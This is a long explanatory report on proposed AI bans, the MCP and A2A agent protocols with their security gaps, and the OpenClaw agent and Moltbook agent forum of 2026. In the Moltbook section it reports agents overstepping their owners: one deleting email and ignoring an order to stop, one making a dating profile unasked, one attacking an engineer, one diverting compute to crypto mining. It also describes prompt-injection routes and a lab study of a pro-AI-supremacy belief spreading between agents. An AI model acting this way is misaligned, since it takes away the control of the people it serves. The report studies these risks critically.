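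Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, opposes the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) because its ban would be permanent and unilateral. He supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years. Roll Call reported that the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

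By November Casar was calling a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, and he thought some Republicans might support it. But when an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which, as Reason notes, uses the term once and never defines it.

### What the calls would mean for an AI system's connections

Only Tegmark's list would forbid a connection as such.

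| Call | What it would forbid | Internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark's list, 2023 | Four practices in developing powerful AI | Forbidden |
| Bengio's proposal, 2023 | Powerful autonomous systems not proven safe | No separate rule, but the system could not act through it |
| Beijing red lines, 2024 | Abilities such as self-copying and serious cyberattack | Allowed if the system can't use it to cross a line |
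| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | No separate rule |
| US bill, 2026 | Superintelligence and systems with a precursor trait | No separate rule in the sponsors' summary |

Developers might still be able to comply with the Beijing red lines by isolating their models. A model with the skills to attack a bank cannot do so from a computer with no outside connection, as long as the barrier holds. The American bill is stricter because it bans possession of a system with a listed trait, so a company could break the law with a model that it always kept behind an air gap.

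None of the first four calls includes a rule about messages between agents, and neither does the sponsors' summary of the bill. The summary's omission is a little odd, since the sponsors cite secret messages between OpenAI's agents as a reason for the bill.

### Why tools tend to become agents

In 2016, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made the best-known economic argument against proposals like Bengio's. A tool gives advice that a person must read and act on, whereas an agent acts immediately and can do so thousands of times a day. A company that removes that person from the process saves time and wages, which puts pressure on its competitors to do the same. Branwen added that agents are likely to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what to look up or which experiment to run learns faster than one limited to what people give it.

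OpenAI's path from WebGPT to Operator fits the first half of the argument well. Bengio's own post lends some support to the second. He explains that many different theories of cause and effect can fit the same data unless the data include enough experimental results. A scientist that never experiments will therefore stay unsure about things that a single test could settle. People can run the test for it, but more slowly.

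A defender of the ban can answer that governments often prohibit profitable things. Tegmark gives the example of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, and says regulation fixed the industry that had sold it. Branwen's argument shows that developers won't stick to tools by choice, which is a reason to have a law. It also shows why the law would be hard to enforce. Regulators can see a drug company selling its product to patients, but a company can run an agent in its own offices without telling anyone.

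Turning a tool into an agent also takes little technical work. Someone could give Bengio's question-answering network a goal and run it in the same kind of loop that an agent uses to book a train ticket. Preventing this would require controlling the software around the model as well as the model itself.

### Whether a company or country would stop alone

Among companies in one country, Tegmark's remark that no player can pause alone works better as an argument for a law that binds them all than as the argument against pausing that people often make of it. Casar made this case when he said no other industry runs on voluntary commitments that reflect each company's own tolerance for risk.

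The problem is harder between countries. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. According to Roll Call, President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China. The bill would make international agreements a goal of US policy, but the domestic pause would not depend on them.

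Tegmark calls the worry about China a red herring. He argues that the Chinese government likes to be in control and would never let a company build something that could overthrow it. He also says that China has already restricted AI companions more than the United States has, and recalls that Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev made nuclear deals although they trusted each other very little.

The comparison is encouraging about motives but less so about verification. Satellites could count missile silos, but they can't show what the computers in a data centre are doing, and an agent can run in any large data centre. A government that wants firm control of its own companies' AI may also want that AI to be as powerful as possible. Bengio's doubts seem more realistic than Tegmark's prediction that agreements would be "quite easy" once there was political will.

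In July 2026, more than 1,100 scientists and senior AI company employees asked for less. Their letter urged the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI. This would leave the decision to slow down for later, but it addresses the problem of checking whether countries that promise to stop have done so. Without such checks, a country has little reason to trust another's promise.

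### Defining "autonomous" in a law

A ban on autonomous AI has to define autonomy, which varies by degree. One agent might place orders of up to £50 by itself and ask its user about anything larger. Another might ask about every order but have a user who always clicks yes. A chatbot with no tools can direct a person who types whatever it suggests, like Alice in Yudkowsky and Soares's thought experiment. A law that required only that a human take part would count the inattentive user as a safeguard.

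The sponsors of the American bill listed abilities instead of using the word, but these are just as hard to define. A poker program that bluffs deceives humans, and much ordinary software modifies its own functions when it installs an update. The bill presumably isn't meant to cover either.

Rules about connections are easier to check, because an inspector can find out whether a system can send requests to outside machines, or has a tool for making payments, without having to decide how autonomous it is. Hilton's line at tasks with real-world side effects is similar. But if such a rule applied to all AI, it would also cover a train-booking assistant, so lawmakers would still have to define "powerful". They could base the definition on the computing power used in training, as the Beijing registration scheme would allow. That number is easy to measure, but it becomes a worse guide to ability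 as training methods improve.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, add a browser or a tool for running commands, and remove the developer's limits. A ban on connecting AI to the internet would have to cover all of these people. The American bill would ban possession, so it would legally cover those in the United States, but the department could hardly search every computer, and it could not recall copies already downloaded abroad.

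Open weights are a serious problem for Bengio's plan too. If he published the weights of a very capable AI Scientist and its question-answering network, someone could turn them into an agent. Keeping the weights secret would avoid this, but fewer outsiders could then check whether the system was as harmless as he hoped.

Governments have a better chance of enforcing a rule before a model's weights are published. Training the most advanced models takes large data centres that few organisations can afford, so a regulator could inspect those developers and forbid them to publish a model that failed its tests. This would not affect models already in circulation, but it could limit how capable the next ones are if the countries where companies train them take part.

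## Standard protocols that let AI agents call tools and each other

Anyone who downloads a model can connect it to tools and to other agents, and since 2024 two open standards have made this much easier. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), created by Anthropic, connects AI applications to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), created by Google, lets agents built by different companies find one another and hand over work.

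Both standards replace custom connections. Connecting each of 20 AI applications to each of 50 tools would take 1,000 custom connectors. A common standard reduces this to 70 implementations, one for each application and each tool. It also means that a new agent can reach thousands of services whose owners don't know it exists.

### One exchange over MCP

MCP standardises the messages in the tool-use loop. An AI application contains a client, which sends requests for the model, and the tools sit on a server, which may run on the user's own computer or belong to another company. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, uses a weather service as its example. An exchange with it runs like this:

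1. The client contacts the server. Each request carries the version of the protocol, a list of what the client can do and usually the client's name.
2. The client asks for the server's tools. The server returns a list, which here contains `get_weather`, a one-line description and a note that the tool needs a city name or zip code.
3. The application shows this list to the model, which chooses `get_weather` and fills in New York.
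4. The client sends the call to the server.
5. The server returns "72°F" and "Partly cloudy", and the client passes this to the model. If the call fails, the model can read the error and try again.

Without its labels, the call in step 4 is very short:

```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_weather",
            "arguments": {"location": "New York"}}}
```

Step 1 used to include a handshake between client and server, after which many servers had to keep a record of each client for the rest of the session. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol project (2026) dropped both the handshake and the session, so that any of a company's machines can answer any request. A client can still check what a server supports before making other requests.

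The model picks a tool from a description that the server's owner wrote, and it can't inspect how the server produces an answer. The owner can also change the list of tools later. The specification therefore recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call and that applications ask for confirmation, but it leaves each developer free to decide how users and tools interact.

### One exchange over A2A

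A2A deals with longer jobs, in which the receiving agent decides for itself how to do the work. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for programmers, explains the first stable version, which the project finished in March 2026. One of his examples is a request for a toll-free route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport. With a route-planning agent from another company, it would go roughly as follows:

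1. The company that runs the route planner publishes an "agent card" at a standard address on its website. The card gives the agent's name and skills, the address for requests and the way to log in.
2. The user's agent reads the card and sends a message with the request and its login details.
3. The route planner creates a task and returns its ID. The task is first "submitted" and then "working". For a quick question, the planner can skip this and reply at once.
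4. The user's agent follows the task by asking now and then, by keeping a connection open or by giving an address to which the planner sends updates. The task may pause if the planner needs more information or another login.
5. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. If the planner has completed it, the result comes back as an "artifact", in this case the route.

The user's agent is never told which model the planner uses, what tools it called or whether it passed on part of the job. The A2A specification calls this principle "opaque execution". Companies have good reasons to want it, since few would reveal their agents' inner workings to a competitor, but it also hides from a customer's agent most of what a supervisor would want to check.

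In practice the two standards overlap. An agent that accepts a task over A2A often uses MCP to carry it out, and a tool on an MCP server may have another AI agent behind it.

### How connection became the default

David Soria Parra, then at Anthropic, suggested an open protocol to his colleague Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024, and the company released it as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) on 25 November. A year later, MCP worked with ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and several popular programming tools. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported more than 10,000 active public servers. On 9 December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after widely used open software.

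Growth then accelerated. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, report more than 700 million downloads of the protocol's programming kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million a month a year earlier. Total downloads have passed 5 billion. Automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly, so downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, but they do show how fast the protocol has spread.

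MCP calls are a better measure of use. ChatGPT users made 98 times as many in August 2026 as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), which doesn't give the January number. Honeycomb, a company whose software helps engineers find faults, said in July that agents made nearly 20% of its customers' interactive queries each month.

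Google launched A2A in April 2025 with more than 50 supporting organisations and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. In August IBM merged a rival protocol into it. By 9 April 2026 it had more than 150 supporters, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), and Microsoft and Amazon had built it into their cloud services. These figures count organisations that back the standard, some of which may hardly use it. The Linux Foundation did not say how many agents can be reached through it.

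The clearest examples of A2A in use are on phones. Huawei's assistant, Celia, uses it to give long jobs to agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent is connecting WeChat to assistants from Huawei and other phone makers in the same way, so users can ask an assistant to send a message or start a call. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes both.

On 17 August 2026 A2A also moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts both standards. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that the foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250 in about eight months. MCP's maintainers and contributors still steer that protocol, as they did before it was donated. Anyone can use an open standard without permission, so neither the foundation nor the maintainers could disconnect an agent.

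The Model Context Protocol (MCP) spread without any company having to decide that all agents should be connected. Each new MCP server made the protocol more useful to every AI application, and each new application gave tool owners another reason to build a server. Once ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all supported MCP, competition made it hard for other developers to leave it out.

### The benefits supporters claim

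Supporters mostly say the standards save work. The Agentic AI Foundation says that engineers in finance and supply chains used to write new code for every pair of agents that had to cooperate, and that this caused more trouble than the agents themselves. A shared standard also makes it easier for a customer to replace one company's agent with a cheaper or faster one. Microsoft's Tina Schuchman credits MCP with letting her company's agent platform grow from dozens of connections to thousands.

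Individual programmers benefit too. Ben Schoepke wanted to make music by voice while looking after a baby, so he built an MCP server for Ableton Live, a music program. Others have connected agents to 3D design software, desk robots and a line of old Japanese computers.

A standard can also help with supervision. Since July 2026, requests sent to MCP servers over the web have had to include the tool's name in a message header. A company can send all its agents' traffic through a gateway that reads these headers and refuses, say, every call to `delete_file`. This would be much harder with hundreds of custom connections that all worked differently.

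Most of these claims come from companies that sell agents or services for agents, and few include figures for the time or money saved. Still, the growth in calls suggests customers find the connections useful. The supervision argument is also sound, but only for traffic that goes through the gateway.

### A trip arranged by three companies' agents

Suppose Maya has a hospital appointment in York and asks her assistant to find a nearby hotel for two nights, for under £400. The assistant, which belongs to a company called Alder, gives the job to a travel agency, Birch. Birch's agent then asks the agent of a hotel chain, Cedar, for a room. All three companies are invented, but every message between them could use the current protocols.

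| Step | Who knows what | Who checks permission |
|---|---|---|
| Maya asks Alder's agent for the trip and agrees that it may use Birch | Alder has her request, her calendar and her reason for travelling | Alder asks Maya |
| Alder's agent sends Birch's agent a task with the dates, the budget and the hospital's address | Birch knows what is in the task, but can't see Maya's conversation with Alder | Birch checks Alder's login |
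| Birch's agent asks Cedar's agent for a room in Maya's name | Cedar knows what Birch chose to send, and may never hear of Alder | Cedar checks Birch's login |
| Cedar's agent books the room with an MCP tool | Only Cedar sees this call | Cedar's booking system checks Cedar's agent |
| The confirmation goes back to Birch, then Alder, then Maya | Maya sees a hotel booking, and Alder may not know how Birch got it | Nobody |

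Every check in the table can succeed even if Maya's wishes aren't met. Birch needed the hospital's address to choose a hotel, but Cedar, the hotel chain, had no need for it. If Birch's agent copied the whole message into its own request, Cedar now knows that Maya has a hospital appointment. Alder asked Maya about Birch, but nobody asked her about Cedar, whose check established only that the request came from Birch.

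Stopping the chain is also difficult. If Maya changes her mind, Alder can ask Birch to cancel, but the request reaches Cedar only if Birch's software passes it on. A2A also doesn't allow finished tasks to be cancelled, so if Cedar has already booked the room, Birch has to start a new task to get the money back. Cedar could block Birch, but that would turn away all of Birch's other customers too.

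Birch can see the most of what happened, since it dealt with both Alder and Cedar. But it has no record of what Maya said to Alder or of what Cedar's agent did with its tools. If Cedar's agent had then asked a fourth company for a taxi, Birch wouldn't know that either. An investigator would need records from every company in the chain, and would first have to find out which companies those were.

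Businesses have long subcontracted like this. A travel agent can give a customer's name to a hotel without either business seeing the whole arrangement, and contracts and privacy law keep most of them honest. Birch and Cedar would probably have a contract too, because Birch's agent needs a login before Cedar's will accept its requests. But AI agents subcontract much faster and can assemble a different chain for each customer. They may also miss what a person at the travel agency might have noticed, that the hotel didn't need to know about the hospital.

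### Too many pairs to approve

One response would be to have someone approve each link between two agents in advance. With n agents, each could pair up with n − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, once from each side, so the number of possible pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2

Ten agents form 45 pairs, which one person could review in an afternoon, but a thousand agents form 499,500. At one minute per pair, reviewing them all would take 8,325 hours, or about four years of full-time work. The next agent would add another 1,000 pairs.

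Even this understates the job, because approving pairs of agents doesn't cover the chains they can form. Someone might sensibly allow Alder to use Birch and Birch to use Cedar without considering what information Alder's customers would want Cedar to receive. Ten agents can form 720 different chains of three (10 × 9 × 8), and a thousand can form nearly a billion.

An organisation can avoid most of this work by approving groups. If it sorts its thousand agents into ten departments, it has to make 55 decisions, one for each of the 45 pairs of departments and one for the links within each department. Group approvals are less precise, though. If each department has 100 agents, letting finance contact travel opens 10,000 links, most of which nobody needs. An organisation could also block everything by default and open a link only when a job requires it. Both methods require a complete list of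 agents and control over the network between them. A large company might manage that for its own agents, but nobody has such a list for the internet.

### Why a ban on links is hard to define

A law or company policy could instead forbid agents to contact other agents at all. This would be hard to enforce because a call between agents usually travels as an ordinary web request, like the ones a browser sends when someone fills in a form. A firewall could look for the version label that requests carry in the current version of A2A. But the label is there to help the two sides understand each other, and agents that exchanged plain text through a web form or by email wouldn't need it.

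The sender may not detect that it is contacting an agent. When Alder's agent calls a tool named `book_hotel`, a simple program may handle the call, or an AI agent may read it and decide what to do, and the reply can look the same either way. The tool's owner could replace the program with an agent overnight. A ban covering only calls that the sender had identified as going to another agent would miss these cases, while a ban covering any website where an AI system might write the answer would rule out search engines and many customer service pages.

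A ban that named the protocols would be easier to draft, but developers could go back to custom connections, which are harder to inspect. Abrahamsson and colleagues also showed in an experiment that agents can exchange information through shared notes without calling each other.

A narrower rule can work where one organisation controls the network. The organisation can block all outside connections except those through its gateway, and keep a list of the services the gateway will contact. This limits what agents can reach without anyone having to decide which of those services count as agents. An approved-address list already restricts a coding agent this way, with the same loss of usefulness.

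### Permissions, identity, logs and user approval

The protocols don't prevent links, but they give the people at each end some control over them through permissions, identity, logs and user approval. In May 2026 the US National Security Agency, which advises on protecting government and defence systems, published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a review of how organisations use these controls. The review says that adoption of the protocol has outpaced the development of its security. The agency bases this on known incidents, research and the specification, and writes "many" or "some" instead of giving counts, so the review shows which failures occur but not how common they are.

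An MCP server can offer different tools to different users according to what each is allowed to do. The NSA found that many servers require no login, and that those that do often don't distinguish permission to read something from permission to delete it. It cites GitHub's MCP server, where users granted access to all their projects at once. A malicious tool could then copy material from a private project into a public one.

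A2A specifies stronger identity checks than MCP does. The 2025 version of the A2A specification required the receiving agent to authenticate every request, although it left companies to arrange the logins themselves. Version 1.0 added signed agent cards, which let an agent's owner prove that a card is genuine. Signing is optional, and a programmers' guide from the Agentic AI Foundation warns that "an unsigned agent card is a suggestion". In MCP, the client's name in each request identifies the software, not the person using it. Agentic AI Foundation staff acknowledged that before the July revision, companies had no clean way to say whether a particular agent was allowed to make a particular call for a particular user.

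That revision also describes how to attach a tracking number to a request so that companies can match their records later. In Maya's case, an investigator could use the number to connect Alder's log with Cedar's if Birch had passed it on and all three agreed to open their logs. The NSA found that many MCP systems kept no logs or recorded very little. In the same revision, the project began to phase out MCP's own logging feature and pointed developers to a general-purpose standard instead, as Model Context Protocol's list of changes (2026) shows. This probably helps companies that already use that standard, but it makes no difference to those that don't keep logs.

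The gap between principle and practice is widest for user approval. The Model Context Protocol documentation says users must understand and explicitly consent to every operation, but the NSA quotes the project's own statement that the protocol can't enforce this. Some applications have no way to record an approval. Others ask once, when the user first connects a server, and don't ask again if the server's owner later changes what it does. Researchers have used this weakness to make an AI application reveal a user's WhatsApp messages. Their server was harmless at first and changed after its second use.

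Approval is harder still when one request requires many calls. To help someone prepare for a meeting, ChatGPT may need to look at a calendar, Slack messages, emails and documents, with at least one call for each. MCP servers can now pause a job to ask about one important step, and the database company Supabase plans to use this before its tools delete data or create a project that costs money. Anthropic made such questions generally available in Claude in November 2026. *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company made long background jobs generally available at the same time. The pauses help only if the server's owner has built them in and correctly guessed which steps matter to the user.

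A related standard for payments, the Agent Payments Protocol, goes further and can carry cryptographic evidence that the user agreed to a purchase. More than 60 organisations supported it by April 2026. Cedar could use this evidence to check that Maya herself had agreed to pay for a room, but not whether she had agreed to let Cedar know about the hospital.

The NSA recommends that organisations filter outgoing connections, run tools in sandboxes and regularly scan their networks for unauthorised MCP servers. The last recommendation implies that some organisations don't know about every server on their networks, which makes connections to those servers hard to control.

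### What developers disclose about their agents

A company that lets its agents work with another company's agents would want to know how those agents behave and who has tested them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey led by Leon Staufer at the University of Cambridge, looked for this kind of information about 30 widely used agents. The researchers searched public material, wrote to the developers, and filled in a standard set of fields for each agent, including eight about safety.

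The *2025 AI Agent Index* reports that no public information was found for 135 of the 240 safety fields. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that the developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and that 23 agents had no data from outside testers. Only four agents had their own system card, a document that describes an agent's abilities, its risks and the tests its developer ran.

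The most autonomous agents were not much better documented. The researchers judged that 13 of the 30 showed the highest levels of autonomy then available. According to the AI Agent Index website, developers disclosed safety tests of the agent itself for only four of these: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from large laboratories that also build the underlying models. Agents that browse the web scored 4 or 5 on the survey's five-level scale of autonomy, so users have little chance to step in while the agents work.

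The Index measures what developers publish, so a blank field doesn't prove that a developer ran no tests. Some may have shared results privately with large customers. The survey also describes the agents as they were at the end of 2025, and several have changed considerably since. But the researchers chose well-known agents, whose makers have more staff and more reason to publish than most. The thousands of smaller agents are unlikely to be better documented.

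Two other findings matter for chains like Maya's. Most of the agents don't tell other people or websites by default that they are AI systems, so a company that wanted to refuse agents would often fail to recognise them. Nearly all of the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. If Alder, Birch and Cedar all run on the same model, an instruction that misleads one of them may well mislead the others, so they may not provide three separate checks on a strange request.

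## OpenClaw and Moltbook, AI agents mixing in the open, 2026

On 24 November 2025 Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published an AI agent that anyone could download, change and run on their own computer. He renamed it several times, once after a trademark complaint from Anthropic, and settled on OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. Moltbook, a forum for such agents, had opened by then. Within days, accounts there were discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion and calling for the end of humanity. So many agents with different owners had never read and answered one another before, and nobody had needed permission to connect them.

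### What OpenClaw can reach

OpenClaw has no language model of its own and relies on one such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. Its owner gives it orders through WhatsApp, Signal or another messaging app, and it can use the owner's files and any accounts the owner has connected. People have had it clear their inboxes, book restaurants and check them in for flights.

An OpenClaw agent can also act without a new instruction. WBUR (2026) describes its "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the agent every 30 minutes and prompts it to do something, so scheduled behaviour can look spontaneous. The agent's character comes from text files that the owner can edit, including SOUL.md, which describes its personality, and MEMORY.md, which holds notes from earlier sessions.

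Security experts worried most that OpenClaw combines access to private data, exposure to material written by strangers and the ability to send messages to the outside. One researcher called this a "lethal trifecta", according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Any two of these are much less dangerous without the third. For example, an agent that reads its owner's email and strangers' web pages can't easily leak the email if it has no way to send anything. But removing any one of them would also remove much of what people install OpenClaw for.

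Some agents caused trouble without any attacker. One sent hundreds of unwanted messages after its owner gave it access to iMessage. Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, had told her agent not to act without her approval, but it began deleting her email. It kept going when she told it to stop, so she ran to her computer and shut it down. Jack Luo, a computer science student, found that his agent had created a dating profile for him and was screening possible matches.

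### Moltbook's agents and their owners

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook on 28 January 2026. It works much like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and communities for different topics. People may read it, but only agents are supposed to post. Schlicht said he had an AI system write the site's code and wrote none of it himself.

More than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within three days, according to Li (2026) in *The Moltbook Illusion*, and the site soon claimed 1.5 million. The security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the site's records, or 88 agents per person. Wiz explains in *Hacking Moltbook* that the site didn't limit how fast anyone could register agents, so one person with a simple script could have added millions.

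Most registered agents seem never to have written anything. In June the site listed 2.9 million registered agents and described 206,839 as human-verified. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) counted 175,036 that had posted or commented by 29 March, and Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, counted 181,585 by 15 June. The two teams collected their data differently, but judging by their counts, few new agents seem to have started posting or commenting after March.

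Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March for an undisclosed sum, and the forum is still running. Steinberger had announced in February that he was joining OpenAI and that a new non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, would look after his software.

### An open database

On the evening of 31 January, Wiz warned Moltbook that anyone on the internet could read and change its database. The database contained 35,000 email addresses, login keys for the 1.5 million agents and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of the conversations included keys to paid services such as OpenAI's. With Wiz's help, Moltbook fixed the security flaws in a little over three hours. Moltbook also went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled every agent's login key.

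The ability to change posts was probably worse than the leak. Thousands of agents were reading the forum, and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that they also worked elsewhere as personal assistants and coding agents. Someone who rewrote a popular post could have shown instructions to many agents with access to their owners' email. Wiz changed one post to prove that this was possible, but did not report any attacks that used the flaw.

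### How much people steered the agents

Outsiders can't see an owner's instructions, so researchers have had to look for indirect signs of who was in control. Li used the timing of posts, because an agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, unlike one whose owner prompts it at odd moments. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 3 and 5 hours give about 0.18. Gaps of half an hour, half an hour, 1 hour and 14 hours have the same average but give about 1.44.

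Li could classify 9,838 accounts that had posted at least five times in two weeks. Of these, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% scored above 1, a sign of human influence. The other 29.9% were in between.

The 44-hour shutdown allowed a check on the method. In the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li says owners had to log their agents back in by hand, so the agents with the most attentive owners came back first. But over the first three days the share of regular accounts was unusually high, at 47.9%, which Li attributes to scheduled agents needing no manual work. The two explanations can't both be right. Irregular timing is also weak evidence of human involvement, because an agent may run on schedule but not post every time.

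*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) gives a much lower estimate, that people steered only 15–20% of active posters to some degree. The study removed automated spam, 58% of the posts collected, and then relied on posting patterns and what owners disclosed in profiles. It could easily have missed owners who steered their agents without mentioning it.

Of 53 agent owners who answered a survey by Lai and colleagues, 50 had changed their agent's setup, and about two thirds made changes at least once a week. In interviews, one owner said he had broadened his agent's subject from food prices to finance because it kept responding to the same things. Another "didn't really care too much" what his agent wrote as long as it earned votes and nobody flagged it as spam. Owners in general may be less attentive, because the survey covered only agents whose writing stood out, and fewer than one in five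 of the owners contacted replied.

These answers suggest that an agent can be both autonomous and steered. It might write a post while its owner is asleep, following instructions the owner rewrote the previous afternoon. For this reason, *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares Moltbook's agents to programmable personas.

Li also traced six themes that had attracted press coverage, including claims of consciousness, hostility to humans and Crustafarianism, a religion about crustaceans. None started with a clearly regular account, but this is weak evidence of human authorship. Li could classify the timing of only four of the originators, and if regular accounts make up 15.3% of the total, four accounts picked at random would include no regular one about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). Better evidence is that anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of the total before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards, though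 some of that fall may be due to people tiring of the joke.

The evidence of manipulation by people is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments Li collected, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between them was 12 seconds. Their share fell to 0.5% after the site intervened.

### Whether instructions and ideas spread

Ideas can spread between agents in the lab. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave six agents a shared programming project. One agent had a belief and instructions to pass it on. The team counted another agent as converted only if that agent's memory file clearly promoted the belief at the end.

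In one run the belief was a love of whales, and agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 began discussing whale culture with one another and set up a project to preserve whale sounds. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents built on DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Ideas mostly failed to spread through an intermediary, and a short warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all of the spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". They found almost no spread of this kind on Moltbook.

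Li's results support the same conclusion. About 91% of the posts and comments on the six famous themes were new posts rather than replies. In threads started by human-influenced accounts, the characteristics of the opening post faded with a half-life of 0.58 replies, so about 30% remained after one reply. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in human networks.

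Attempts at manipulation were still common. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) classed 12.8% of posts from the first 12 days as containing adversarial content. *Agents in the Wild*, which covered roughly the first nine days, found that such posts drew six times as much engagement as normal ones. But a reply or an upvote doesn't mean an agent obeyed. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) measured how common propaganda was, but not how it spread over time.

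Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) did find a slower sort of influence in *MoltNet*, which followed 148,000 agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards and adopted the norms of the communities where they posted.

The reassuring results also have a large gap, because they come from public posts. If an agent read something on Moltbook and then sent one of its owner's files to a stranger, the forum would contain no trace of the transfer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same difficulty for companies, which cannot see or control how another organisation's faulty agent affects their own.

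### Krueger's argument about connected agents

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who founded Evitable, a campaign group on AI risk, took Moltbook as a warning. In *AI agents could pose a risk to humanity*, a Guardian article from March 2026, he argued that AI systems that seem safe when tested alone may behave dangerously on an internet full of other agents. He didn't think testing agents in groups would solve this. New ideas and trends constantly emerge in social settings, so in his view no test can represent the interactions an agent will actually have.

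The difference between the whale experiment and Moltbook supports Krueger in one respect. Beliefs that spread through a team of six agents hardly spread on the forum, so the small test was a poor guide to the larger setting, although the larger setting was milder in this case. But a test does not have to be representative to find a weakness. Papadopoulos and colleagues found one, and a simple remedy for it, with six agents. Representative conditions matter when a developer wants to show that no serious weakness remains. Krueger made this distinction in a later article, writing that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

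Krueger's evidence from Moltbook is less convincing. He accepted that a post proposing a "total purge" of humanity was probably somebody's sick joke, but presumed that the upvotes and sympathetic comments came from other AIs. That is hard to know, because one person could easily run hundreds of accounts. *Agents in the Wild* found that friendly sentiment towards humans outnumbered hostile sentiment by 21 to 1. Krueger also feared that such forums could become a "breeding ground" for rogue AI, but Lai and colleagues found that the typical agent became more repetitive over its first weeks on Moltbook.

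Krueger suggested that agents should have clear, limited purposes, that their makers should have to show they are fit for those purposes, and that companies should report statistics on how people use them. These ideas suit a company's product better than OpenClaw, which is a general assistant and runs on machines its maker can't observe. Krueger thought it would be hard to stop people from using the software that turns a chatbot into an agent, because it is open source, and he preferred enforceable international limits on how capable AI may become.

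Later that month Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, went further and called for a global shutdown of advanced AI development by controlling the chips it needs. He cited Yue's inbox, an agent that published an attack on an engineer who had rejected its code, and a Chinese agent that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. As he describes them, each case involved one agent acting alone. The cases are good reasons to restrict what an agent can reach, but they provide little evidence about the danger of agents meeting. Before Moltbook existed, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, had published an essay urging governments to respond quickly to the risks of interacting agents.

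### The case that it was theatre

Many observers thought Moltbook was a performance that people had mistaken for a society. Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review called it "AI theater", and Wiz concluded that it was largely people "operating fleets of bots". The programmer Simon Willison said the agents were acting out science fiction from their training data, though he also saw evidence that agents had become much more powerful in recent months. In *Moltbook*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discussed a prominent agent that kept promoting its owner's app. He thought this was "less a story about AI rebellion than one about excessive AI loyalty", and that a person may have directly controlled some of what the agent did.

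The sceptics were largely right about the posts that made headlines, but the forum is still unsafe for an agent to read. A malicious instruction works equally well whether a person or a program wrote it, and people with something to gain have more reason to write one. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, at first called Moltbook one of the most incredible things he had seen, but later called it "a dumpster fire" and warned people not to run the software on their computers.

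### Warnings and workplace bans

Moltbook's main restriction, introduced in February, was meant to keep people out. Anyone who wanted to post had to solve a garbled maths problem about lobsters faster than a human could read it. A person could get past this by giving the problem to an AI system.

Even one of OpenClaw's own developers warned that it was far too dangerous for anyone who couldn't use a command line. In February, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared it to a virus, but by May the company was testing an OpenClaw-based product internally.

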